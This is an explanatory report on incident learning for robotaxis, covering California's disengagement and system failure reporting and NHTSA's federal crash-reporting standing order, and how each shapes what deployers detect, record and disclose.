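# Learning from incidents in deployed AI: what robotaxi disengagement and crash reporting shows

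## How robotaxi fleets work and what learning from an incident involves

A robotaxi is a taxi without a human driver. Software drives it through ordinary traffic, using cameras and other sensors to track its surroundings. Since 2014, California has required companies that test these vehicles to report the vehicles' failures, and the US federal government has required crash reports since 2021. No other kind of deployed AI has as long a public record of failures, so robotaxis are a good case for studying how a deployer, meaning a company that runs an AI system in real use, learns from failures and near misses.

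Robotaxi fleets are now fairly large. By November 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). It had 13 operating areas in the United States (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026) and 4,488 driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). In China, Baidu runs a service that had reached 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026).

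California's figures are the most detailed. Using state data, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's vehicles drove 33.3 million miles in the state between July and September, nearly half of them without a rider. At that mileage, a fault that appears once in a million miles would occur about 33 times in a quarter. Because the vehicles largely share their software, a fault found in one is probably present in the others.

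### Who is driving

Engineers and regulators sort vehicles by the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The table's descriptions of human duties follow the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), under which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, collects crash reports.

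| Level | Name | What the human must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drive, with help in either steering or speed control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Stay fully engaged while the system controls both steering and speed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Be ready to take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, inside the system's limited conditions |
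| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, anywhere |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), and robotaxis are Level 4. A Level 2 car might cross a city without a mistake, but it still counts as driver assistance because the person behind the wheel is the driver and has to watch the whole way.

Test vehicles are harder to classify. A robotaxi prototype with an employee watching from the driver's seat looks like a Level 2 car from the outside, and the employee does much the same work as a Level 2 driver. NHTSA classifies the vehicle by what the company is trying to build, so a prototype of a future ADS counts as an ADS, with or without a safety operator aboard. California also considers the design goal. Under the *Order to Adopt*, the text of the 2026 rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), officials may decide the question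 using evidence such as company demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage.

The same rules define most of the remaining terms. The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment, including steering, braking, accelerating, watching for and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions a company designed its system for, such as certain types of road or times of day.

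When the system malfunctions or the vehicle leaves its domain, a person or the system has to perform the *fallback*. A person can take over the driving, or either can bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 3 system can hand the fallback to a human, but a Level 4 system has to perform it without one. A stable stop can still cause harm, for example if a robotaxi stops in a live traffic lane and blocks a fire engine. California counts an *immobilization* when a driverless vehicle stops in a travel lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away.

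People still support these vehicles in several roles. A *safety driver* sits in the driver's seat of a test vehicle, watches both the road and the system, and can take over immediately. A *remote assistant* gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal from a distance, for instance that it may go around a stalled lorry, while the ADS keeps driving. A *remote driver* steers and brakes the vehicle from a distance in real time. California sets stricter requirements for remote drivers, who need a dedicated permit, than for remote assistants, who need only an ordinary driver's licence, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

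Remote assistance is routine. By Hubbard's count, Waymo's remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 206 miles.

All of these people are also witnesses. A safety driver who brakes hard knows that something went wrong and can write down what it was. Once a company removes the safety driver, it has to find out about these problems in other ways.

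### The learning loop

From here on, *incident* means any crash, near miss, rule violation or failure that a deployer could learn from. A *near miss* is an event that caused no harm but could have if circumstances had been slightly different. Learning from an incident takes seven steps, together called the *learning loop*: detect, record, classify, report, investigate, change and check.

In an invented case, a robotaxi in commercial service is travelling at the 25 mph speed limit on a city street when a cyclist swings out around a double-parked van. The ADS brakes about a second later than a careful human would, and the car travels about 11 metres in that time. It stops half a metre from the cyclist, who wobbles, shouts and rides on. The only passenger was looking at a phone.

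Someone or something has to *detect* the event. The cyclist may not know whom to call and has no injury to report. Under California's new rules, a police officer who sees a robotaxi commit a traffic violation can send the company a notice, but no officer was there. That leaves the vehicle's own data, which the company can search for signs such as hard braking or a small gap. But the search may rely on output from the same perception software that picked up the cyclist late. If that software never placed a cyclist in the lane, the log will show only a sharp stop with no apparent cause.

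The company must then *record* enough to reconstruct what happened. Sensors produce more data than a fleet can easily keep, so a company may save only short clips around events that set off a trigger. A clip that starts when the car brakes misses the crucial second before. The company also needs to record the software version, because an update may change how the car behaves. Finally, it needs a measure of *exposure*, the amount of activity in which the incident could have happened. Here the natural measure is the number of cyclists the fleet passed, which is harder to count than miles.

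To *classify* the event, an analyst decides which other events it resembles. Filing it as "late response to a cyclist emerging from behind a parked vehicle" groups it with the handful of events that might share its cause, while "hard braking, no contact" groups it with every stop for a pigeon or a plastic bag. The public record contains much more basic classification errors. NHTSA found that, under earlier versions of its crash-reporting order, companies had labelled Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2.

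Next, whoever holds the record must *report* it to people who can act on it. Inside the company, those people are the engineers responsible for the relevant software, and the learning process stops if the operations team closes the ticket because nobody was hurt. The law may not require the company to report the incident to anyone outside. NHTSA's standing order covers crashes, and a crash requires physical impact. The version of California's new hard-braking reports that the DMV outlined in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covered only vehicles in testing, and only on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher. The invented robotaxi was in commercial service on a 25 mph street.

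To *investigate* an incident is to look for a cause that the company can act on. "The cyclist pulled out suddenly" is true but doesn't identify such a cause. Investigators who went further would replay the sensor data and might find that the software had merged the visible half of the cyclist with the van until the two moved apart. They would then ask why testing had not caught this. California now requires companies applying for a permit to describe their procedures for root-cause analysis in a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. These descriptions do not prove that staff follow the procedures.

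The *change* may be new training data, a rewritten rule, a different sensor setting or a temporary ban on certain streets. It can be too narrow, so that the car responds correctly when a van hides a cyclist but still brakes late when a lorry does. It can also cause problems in other situations, such as making the car brake hard for every bicycle chained to a railing.

The last step is to *check* that the fix worked, and a lack of repeat incidents can easily mislead. Suppose the old software braked late, on average, once in every 100,000 encounters with cyclists. Even if the fix does nothing, there is a 37% chance that the next 100,000 encounters will pass without a late brake. The fleet would need about 300,000 encounters without a late brake to bring that chance down to 5%. A company that counts weeks without a repeat, rather than encounters with cyclists, can easily mistake a winter with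 few cyclists for a successful fix.

These last two steps failed in a 2026 case. In May, Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones, which led to a restriction and to corrective actions by the company. Waymo also paused freeway rides nationwide, then brought them back gradually from late July. On November 5, as Sataua reported, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the DMV said that cars had kept entering such zones despite the changes. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Somebody had clearly detected, recorded and reported the earlier incidents. Either the fix was inadequate or the check before the return to service was too weak to reveal that it was, and quite possibly both. Waymo said that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a system that tracked only crashes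 would have missed them.

The DMV acted before a full investigation, calling the freeway operations an "imminent hazard". Its rules reserve that term for conditions where severe injury is likely enough that operations should stop or shrink before an inquiry can finish.

### Who learns, and what else the data are for

In the *internal loop*, the company learns. It holds the sensor data and controls the software, so it can go through all seven steps without anyone outside hearing of the event. In the *external loop*, regulators, rival companies and the public learn, but only from what the company must disclose by law or chooses to disclose. If the engineers in the invented case find and fix the fault with hidden cyclists, their own fleet becomes safer. A rival whose software has the same weakness gains nothing, and may discover it only after a cyclist is hurt. California's safety case gives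 outsiders limited information, since companies must include examples of safety incidents they detected and how they dealt with them. However, the company chooses which examples to include, and they go to the DMV.

Three public bodies matter most to the external loop in California:

- The DMV grants permits to test and deploy the vehicles on the state's roads, and can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions, as set out in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).
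- The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) authorizes companies to carry passengers and charge fares, and collects quarterly data from them, under the programmes described in CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.
- NHTSA oversees safety defects and recalls across the whole country, and can order companies to hand over information.

Their powers overlap. Waymo needed approval from both state agencies for its 2026 expansion across the Bay Area and Southern California, as Maxwell noted in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026). NHTSA can open a defect investigation based on incidents without a crash, even though its standing order does not require companies to report such incidents.

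Besides learning from incident reports, people can use them to rank companies by incident count or to punish a company for an incident. Both uses are legitimate, but they need different data and change what companies are willing to write down.

A company learns more from incidents when it keeps detailed records of every late brake, including doubtful cases. Ranking companies requires uniform definitions and a common measure of exposure, and without them the ranking can favor the wrong company. Suppose two companies have the same fleet and the same driving, but one uses more sensitive triggers for logging events and records 400 near misses with cyclists, while the other records 40. The second company would look ten times safer, although it would only have recorded fewer events and would have less to learn from. The California DMV has said that the state's old reports on disengagements, the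 occasions when autonomous mode switched off during testing, were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Learning also undermines ranking because the better a company is at fixing its cars, the less useful its old miles are for judging the cars now on the road. In Waymo's own comparison, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that such totals are hard to interpret because the software and the vehicles keep changing.

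Whether punishment encourages reporting depends on what is punished. NHTSA can seek civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day from a company that answers its standing order late, incompletely or untruthfully, which pushes companies to report. Penalising the incident itself discourages reporting, at least when only the company knows about it. A restriction on service can have the same effect as a fine. The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving to protect the public, but lost service still costs the company money. Hubbard linked a dip in Waymo's California rides over the summer to the earlier freeway pause. An employee deciding whether to log a doubtful near miss in a construction zone would have reason to consider such losses.

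## Disengagements: what California counted and why it stopped

Counting the times safety drivers take over from the software could reveal faults before anyone gets hurt. California tried to do this for test vehicles with its disengagement reports. The DMV published the reports every year and abolished the reporting requirement on April 28, 2026.

### What counted as a disengagement

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined when "a deactivation of the autonomous mode" counted as a disengagement. With a safety driver aboard, a deactivation counted if "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or if "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the driver to switch off autonomous mode and take manual control at once. In a driverless test vehicle, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required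 it.

California DMV officials described the rule quite differently when they repealed it. Their *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules says companies had been required to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". Four cases show how much the two versions differ.

| Case | Legal definition | DMV's 2026 description |
| --- | --- | --- |
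| Precautionary takeover: a child with a ball stands near the kerb, and the driver takes over before the car does anything wrong | Unclear, because safe operation may not have *required* it | Counts |
| Planned stop: the driver switches the system off at the end of a shift | Does not count | Counts |
| Handover by the system: a sensor fails and the system asks the driver to take over | Counts as a detected failure | Counts |
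| Takeover later judged unnecessary: the driver brakes for a merging lorry, and a simulation suggests that the car would have braked in time | Unclear, because the definition does not settle whether the driver's judgement or the simulation decides | Counts |

The third case is less clear if the system hands over because fog has taken it outside its operational design domain. Nothing has failed, and the system has done what its designers intended. Two companies could, in good faith, differ on whether to report that handover.

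For each disengagement, the company had to state the type of road, whether a driver was aboard, and who or what had initiated it, and describe the facts in plain language. It also had to give each vehicle's monthly autonomous miles. Each report covered the year from December 1 to November 30 and was due by January 1, so the DMV might not receive a report of a disengagement on December 1, 2024, until thirteen months later. A new permit holder's first report could cover almost two years.

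### The last year of reports

Between December 2024 and November 2025, companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads, according to the California DMV. Three of them drove about half of those miles. The mileages and counts below come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog based on the DMV's data.

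| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 100,000 miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 1.6 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 5.2 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 155 |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the DMV's later description of the rule. If a test car covers 200 miles in a shift, Zoox's total would amount to about 6,000 shifts. Somebody would have switched autonomous mode off at the end of nearly every one, yet Zoox reported 20 disengagements. Even Nuro's 646 miles would be about three shifts. The companies were clearly not reporting every deactivation, so they must have been deciding which ones counted.

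That is one reason the rates can't be used to rank the companies. Zoox reported about a third as many disengagements per mile as Waymo, a gap too large to be luck. If disengagements occur independently, Zoox's 20 events are compatible with a true rate of one per 39,000 to 99,000 miles, while the range for Waymo is about one per 17,000 to 22,000. But the difference could come from the software, the roads, the caution of the safety drivers or how each company chose which takeovers to report.

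Disengagement counts also depend on the purpose of the testing. A company that sends a new vehicle into an unfamiliar neighbourhood is looking for failures and should expect to find some. California's count excluded Waymo's established driverless service, which ran under a deployment permit, so Waymo's 174 disengagements may have come disproportionately from newer software and harder places. Zoox may have tested a different mix of software and places.

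Nuro's figures show that comparing a company with its own past is also difficult. In 2024 it reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles, or one every 2,044 miles. A year later the average distance between disengagements had fallen by more than two thirds. Consumer Watchdog took this as evidence against Nuro's planned robotaxi service with Uber. It may have been right, and a change of that size deserves an explanation, but harder routes, a new vehicle or a stricter logging policy could have caused the drop. The group's headline, that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention, also treats an average as a maximum. If disengagements occurred at random, about a third of 700-mile stretches would have passed without one.

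Some firms reported no disengagements in 2023, but a zero means little without the number of miles driven. Over 10,000 miles, a company with Zoox's 2025 rate would have an 85% chance of no disengagements, one with Waymo's rate would have a 59% chance, and one with Nuro's rate would have almost no chance. A zero over that distance might therefore rule out a very high rate of reported disengagements, but it doesn't show whether the system is good or excellent, or whether the company reports very little.

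*Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, a study of the reports from 2014 to 2017, describes the manufacturers' data as "fragmented" but uses them to analyse what triggered disengagements and how far vehicles drove before failing. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) uses the 2022 and 2023 reports to identify the technology's current limitations. The data are better suited to finding such limitations than to ranking manufacturers. If many reports describe trouble with construction zones, for example, engineers can investigate it even when nobody knows how many similar takeovers went unreported.

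### Why fewer disengagements need not mean safer cars

The usual inference that a company with fewer disengagements per mile than another has safer cars depends on at least five assumptions.

1. *Every disengagement marks a danger that the software created.* This is often false. The driver who took over near the child with the ball may have prevented nothing. A careful driver adds many such events to the count, and the software is no worse for it.
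2. *Safety drivers catch every danger.* A driver who is tired, or who has come to trust the car, can miss a late response to a cyclist. If the cyclist gets out of the way, the car's record stays clean. Poor supervision then lowers the disengagement rate.
3. *Companies report the same events.* The legal definition left too much to judgement for this to be likely, and the figures show that companies were selecting.
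4. *The miles are equally difficult.* An hour on an empty freeway produces far more miles than an hour in a crowded city centre, and probably fewer occasions to take over.
5. *The test cars represent the cars that the public meets.* A company may test one software version while its commercial fleet runs another, in different places and without anyone in the driver's seat.

The first three can be put into a simple formula. Leaving aside handovers that the system itself starts,

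reported rate = r × (c × h + p)

where *h* is the number of dangerous situations that the software creates per 10,000 miles, *c* is the share that safety drivers catch, *p* is the number of precautionary takeovers per 10,000 miles, and *r* is the share of all takeovers that the company reports.

Suppose company A's software creates one dangerous situation per 10,000 miles. Its drivers catch 95% of these situations and make four precautionary takeovers over the same distance. The company reports every takeover, so its reported rate is 4.95 per 10,000 miles. Company B's software creates three dangerous situations over that distance. Its drivers catch 80% of them and make 0.1 precautionary takeovers, and the company reports half of all takeovers, so its reported rate is 1.25. Company B appears about four times as safe, although its software creates three times as many dangerous situations and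 its drivers miss twelve times as many.

A falling disengagement rate is decent evidence that the software is improving if it comes from one company over a few months, with the same routes, drivers and logging policy. Only the company is likely to know whether all of these stayed the same.

Publishing the rate might also make safety drivers slower to take over. A driver who knows that each takeover will worsen a figure that journalists and investors read may wait a second longer to see whether the car can handle the situation, which would improve the rate but make testing more dangerous. Managers could cause this delay without ordering it, just by questioning every takeover that turned out to be unnecessary.

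The evidence for this worry is indirect. Consumer Watchdog's press release shows that a poor rate can bring bad publicity. The California DMV acknowledged that the old count could reflect "conservative safety practices", so a company could look worse for being careful. Neither shows that any driver held back from taking over. The annual reports could not show it either, because they did not record takeovers that drivers decided against. Better evidence would have to come from the companies, such as cabin video of drivers who reached for the wheel and then stopped.

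### Driverless service and Assembly Bill 3061

The disengagement rule covered only testing, so companies did not have to report disengagements in the services they ran under a deployment permit. This left out most of the driving Waymo now does. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's vehicles drove about ten times as far in California in the third quarter of 2026 as its test cars did in the entire last reporting year.

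State legislators tried to close this gap with *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (California Legislature, 2024), introduced by Assembly Member Matt Haney. The bill included a finding that the DMV neither collected nor reported data after a company moved from testing to full deployment. It would have required companies to report crashes and disengagements under both testing and deployment permits from July 31, 2025. Companies would also have filed quarterly summaries of their mileage, immobilizations and traffic violations. From 2028, the DMV would have had to publish the reports in machine-readable form.

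During the bill's passage, legislators replaced the old definition of a disengagement with a much broader one. It covered cases where autonomous mode needed to be deactivated, where "a human intervention is needed", or where the technology could not continue driving. Read literally, the second case might have included remote assistance. At the rate Hubbard found for Waymo, a single company could then have reported more than half a million disengagements a year. These reports could have been very useful for finding where the software gets stuck, but they would have been a worse count of dangerous events than the reports they replaced unless companies separated routine advice from urgent intervention.

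The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 65 to 4 (LegiScan, *Votes*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 27, 2024, which left the matter to the DMV. He supported the bill's aim but considered its timeline for the DMV infeasible (The Verge Today, *California governor signs veto autonomous vehicle law*). The same day, he vetoed a separate bill on driverless lorries, and in that veto message he pointed to draft DMV rules that would strengthen reporting (Office of the Governor of California, *AB 2286 Veto Message*, 2024).

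### The repeal

The California DMV's proposal of April 25, 2025 kept disengagement reports, and the industry objected to what it saw as an expansion. The department took written comments until June 9 and held a hearing in San Francisco the next day, attended by manufacturers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies. It then dropped the reports from the revised text it released in December, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

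Companies mainly argued that the California DMV was about to collect three overlapping measures, since disengagements, immobilizations and system failures all capture occasions when the ADS stops driving. They said disengagements have the weakest connection to safety of the three, because drivers often switch the system off for discretionary or routine reasons, especially during testing. The DMV accepted this and added that disengagement reports had not given "meaningful safety insights", and that the narrower measure would spare companies from reporting events with no bearing on safety.

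Precautionary takeovers are indeed a poor measure of how safely software drives, and a rule that leaves them out no longer makes a company look worse for having cautious drivers. The complaint about routine deactivations is much weaker, because the legal definition did not include them and the mileage figures show that companies had been leaving them out. If some companies had misunderstood the rule, the DMV could have clarified it.

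The case against repeal is that it removed useful information along with the noise. The old definition covered takeovers needed for safety even when no component had failed. Such a takeover can be the only sign that software has misjudged a situation. Legislators had voted by large majorities to extend disengagement reporting to commercial fleets, and less than two years later the state ended it for test fleets too. Campaigners also lost a source they had used, however roughly, to question companies' plans.

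The change also left a gap in the record. The last annual reports covered the period up to November 30, 2025, and the replacement reports became compulsory on August 26, 2026, 120 days after the new rules took effect. For almost nine months in between, companies had no general requirement to report their safety drivers' takeovers to the DMV, though they still had to report crashes.

### What replaced the count

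For vehicles tested with a safety driver, the closest successor is the *system failure report*. It covers each time the driver takes over in response to what the rules call a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV defines this as a malfunction in the ADS or another vehicle system that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

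Companies file these reports monthly, by the first business day on or after the 15th of the following month. A failure on September 1 should reach the DMV by mid-October; under the old rule, it could have taken more than a year. Companies must also report when they had no failures, so officials can tell a month without failures from a missing report. Each entry gives the date and time, the coordinates to four decimal places (about 11 metres), and a plain-language account of the underlying cause, sorted into predefined categories.

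The DMV can also ask for more about a particular failure, including up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event, the steering and braking commands, and camera footage showing what the system was tracking. These records are far more useful for an investigation than the old summaries. But the required fields do not include the vehicle's identification number or its software version. Companies give the DMV the software version when they register a test vehicle, but the entry does not link the failure to that vehicle. An official who wanted to know whether failures had increased after an update would have to ask the company.

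Under the new rule, a planned stop no longer counts as a disengagement, and a precautionary takeover now counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction. A handover after a sensor fails still counts if the fault prevents reliable driving. A handover at the edge of the operational design domain apparently does not count, because the rules treat leaving the domain as separate from a system failure.

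The rule explicitly requires companies to report all system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened without the takeover. A company can no longer omit a failure because a simulation predicted that the car would have missed the lorry, but it could still use that simulation to argue that there was no malfunction.

The system failure report is one of several that California now requires. The table is based on the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to permit holders. Braking events are stops or slowdowns hard enough to meet a numerical threshold.

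| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes | Five-day, update and monthly reports | Five-day, update and monthly reports | Five-day, update and monthly reports |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, where a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over (Level 3) |
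| Immobilizations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly (Levels 4 and 5) |
| Braking events | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Within 72 hours of receipt, or 24 if marked for priority review | Within 72 hours of receipt, or 24 if marked for priority review | Within 72 hours of receipt, or 24 if marked for priority review |

The first quarterly reports were due by September 30, 2026. Companies with deployed fleets must now regularly give the DMV data that the old rule never required, which partly achieves what Assembly Bill 3061 had sought. But they file no system failure reports for commercial robotaxis, because these cars have no driver aboard to take over. If a robotaxi makes a dangerous mistake and keeps driving, the mistake appears in these reports only if the car crashes or a police officer issues a notice.

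### Wrong decisions without a malfunction

Suppose a robotaxi under test is waiting to turn left across traffic. Its sensors and computers are working normally, and it has correctly measured the speed of an oncoming motorcycle. The software calculates that the gap is large enough, and the car starts to turn. The safety driver thinks the gap is too small and brakes. Under the old definition this was probably a disengagement, because safe operation required the driver to take over. Whether it is a system failure depends on what counts as a malfunction.

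In ordinary engineering usage, a malfunction is a departure from what the designers intended. This car did what its software was built to do, but the software was wrong. Its performance was not obviously "degraded" either, since it might make the same turn every time. On this narrow reading, the company has nothing to report. The California DMV recognises the distinction elsewhere in the same rules, which require a company's safety case to address both *functional safety*, which concerns hazards from malfunctions, and *safety of the intended function*, which concerns hazards from a system that works as designed. The definition of a system failure uses the language of functional safety.

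A broader reading is also defensible. A system that turns in front of motorcycles is not driving reliably, even if all its components work. The cause categories also include construction and the actions of other road users, neither of which would normally break a sensor or crash a computer. The DMV may therefore expect companies to report cases in which the software could not handle its surroundings. But the DMV repeatedly refers to malfunction, degradation and system reliability in its stated reasons for the change, and a company that preferred the narrow reading could cite those reasons.

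After a safety driver gives a reason for a takeover, someone at the company decides whether it was a response to a malfunction before any entry goes to the DMV. The DMV can request detailed data about a failure and has a general power to ask about incidents on public roads, but it has to know what to ask about. If a driver brakes in time during a left turn, there may be no record of it outside the company. The DMV's braking reports would not necessarily reveal it either, because they cover braking by the ADS and in this case the driver braked.

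Companies also have a reason to read the definition narrowly. When they apply to extend driverless testing to new areas or higher speeds, they must submit their record of system failures from the previous year. Each doubtful case that a company classifies as a driver's precaution makes that record look better. The DMV could reduce this discretion by stating that a takeover counts whenever the safety driver reasonably believed that the software's decision was unsafe. This rule would return some precautionary takeovers to the data and would also count the left turn.

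## Reportable crashes: the federal standing order

NHTSA requires companies to report a crash whether the software malfunctioned, worked as designed or had nothing to do with it, and whether the vehicle was in testing or carrying paying passengers. California, by contrast, now counts a safety driver's takeover only if the company decides that the system malfunctioned.

NHTSA served Standing General Order 2021-01 (the *standing order*) on 108 companies on June 29, 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Until then, NHTSA had relied on older early-warning rules that were poorly suited to automated vehicles. Under those rules, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), manufacturers filed quarterly reports that covered only some deaths and injuries, and only after a third party had claimed or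 alleged a defect. The reports did not identify which vehicles had automation. A company that operated robotaxis but did not make vehicles or equipment usually had nothing to file.

NHTSA has amended the standing order three times. The current version took effect on June 16, 2025, and covers both automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 driver assistance.

### Crash, notice and engaged

A *crash* is a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any property damage, injury or death. A vehicle can be involved without touching anything if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed to another vehicle's impact, or if someone alleges that it did. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted a broad and objective definition so that companies would make fewer judgement calls. This works well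 for impacts, which are matters of fact, but companies must still judge whether a robotaxi "contributed" to another vehicle's collision unless someone has alleged that it did.

The time limit for reporting a crash starts when a company has *notice* of it. A company has notice once it receives information about the crash from any source and in any form, such as the vehicle's own data, a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the information or disagrees with it. NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and a company that could wait for confirmation might wait a long time. The one exception is a crash that a company knows about only from another company's report, if it has nothing material to add.

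The definition is broad, but it covers only what a company has heard. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, notes that companies must pass on new information but don't have to take further steps to gather it. A manufacturer whose cars send back little data may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts the company.

A system was *engaged* if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. Attempts to switch it on also count, even if they failed. At 65 mph a car covers about 870 metres in 30 seconds, so the window includes crashes that happen well after a human has taken over. NHTSA chose this window to allow for the time a handover takes and for confusion about who is driving. Without a window, a crash would not appear in the data if the system switched itself off one second before impact.

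The window also includes some crashes caused entirely by the human driver. That seems reasonable for a screening tool, because NHTSA can set aside irrelevant reports but can't follow up on crashes that go unreported. The window rarely matters for a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

### The rules since June 2025

A company has five calendar days from notice to report a crash in which:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
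- any vehicle in the crash struck a *vulnerable road user*, meaning anyone outside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist;
- an air bag deployed in any of the vehicles; or
- a tow truck removed any of the vehicles, if the crash involved an ADS.

Less serious ADS crashes go into monthly reports, due by the 15th of the month after the company receives notice. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a company that hears of a crash on November 12 and must report it by December 15. Monthly reports cover crashes in which the company can reasonably expect property damage to exceed $1,000. If the expected damage is $1,000 or less, the company must still report the crash if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object. Level 2 systems have no monthly reporting requirement.

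Companies must update a five-day report when they learn something materially new about any of nine fields, including the highest alleged severity, whether the system was engaged and the narrative. They do not have to update monthly reports, but if a driver in a crash first reported as minor turns out to have gone to hospital, the crash now meets a five-day criterion and the company must file a five-day report.

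NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to keep three fields confidential: the name of the automation version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. NHTSA withholds a properly claimed field until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid. These three fields are probably the ones a rival would most want to learn from. With all three blacked out, a reader can see that a robotaxi hit a cyclist on a certain type of road in a certain month, but not that a parked van had hidden the cyclist from the robotaxi's sensors.

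The maximum penalty for a related series of violations is $139,356,994, or about 5,000 days of penalties at the daily maximum. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit titled *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

### What changed from the earlier versions

| | 2021 | 2023 | Since June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | One day, with an update on day ten | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days; a vehicle must have struck the vulnerable road user |
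| Air bag or tow-away only | One day | Five days | Five days; tow-aways count for ADS only |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, subject to the $1,000 line and its exceptions |
| A month with nothing to report | Company must confirm it | Company must confirm it | No filing |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | Each reports | One report, unless another company has materially different information |
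| Maximum daily penalty | $22,992 | $26,315 | $27,874 |

The 2021 penalty figures come from Jones Day's *Hands Off No More* (2021). The August 2021 amendment did not change the substance of the order. Walters and Watkins (2023) identify the five-day track and a revised definition of "engaged" as the main changes of 2023 in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. The 2025 amendment reduced what companies must report.

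Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays and made errors more likely. NHTSA agreed that the burden was not worth it, because it often did not follow up for several days. It added that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. The first reason is convincing, but the second is less so, because a short deadline matters most for companies that want to hide something, and they are the least likely to call voluntarily.

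An easily overlooked change narrowed the rule on vulnerable road users. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) covered any crash that "involved" such a person, including someone who had allegedly influenced how a vehicle in the crash was driven. If a robotaxi had swerved around a pedestrian and dented a parked car in 2024, the company would have had one day to report it. Now the crash would go into a monthly report unless it met another five-day criterion, even though the pedestrian's role is what would interest an engineer.

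Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. This saves paperwork, but nobody at a company now has to state in writing that there were no reportable crashes that month. NHTSA also can no longer tell whether a company had nothing to report or failed to file a report, a distinction California can make with its system failure reports.

### Four crashes under the rules

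The next table applies the 2023 and 2025 versions to four invented crashes. In each, the ADS was engaged, nobody went to hospital, no air bag deployed and no vehicle needed a tow.

| Crash | 2023 version | Since June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A car hits a stationary robotaxi from behind and causes $600 of damage | Monthly report | No report |
| A robotaxi scrapes a pole, with no other vehicle involved | Monthly report | Monthly report |
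| A robotaxi touches a cyclist, who is unhurt | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| A robotaxi brakes and two cars behind it collide with each other | Monthly report | Monthly report if the damage exceeds $1,000 |

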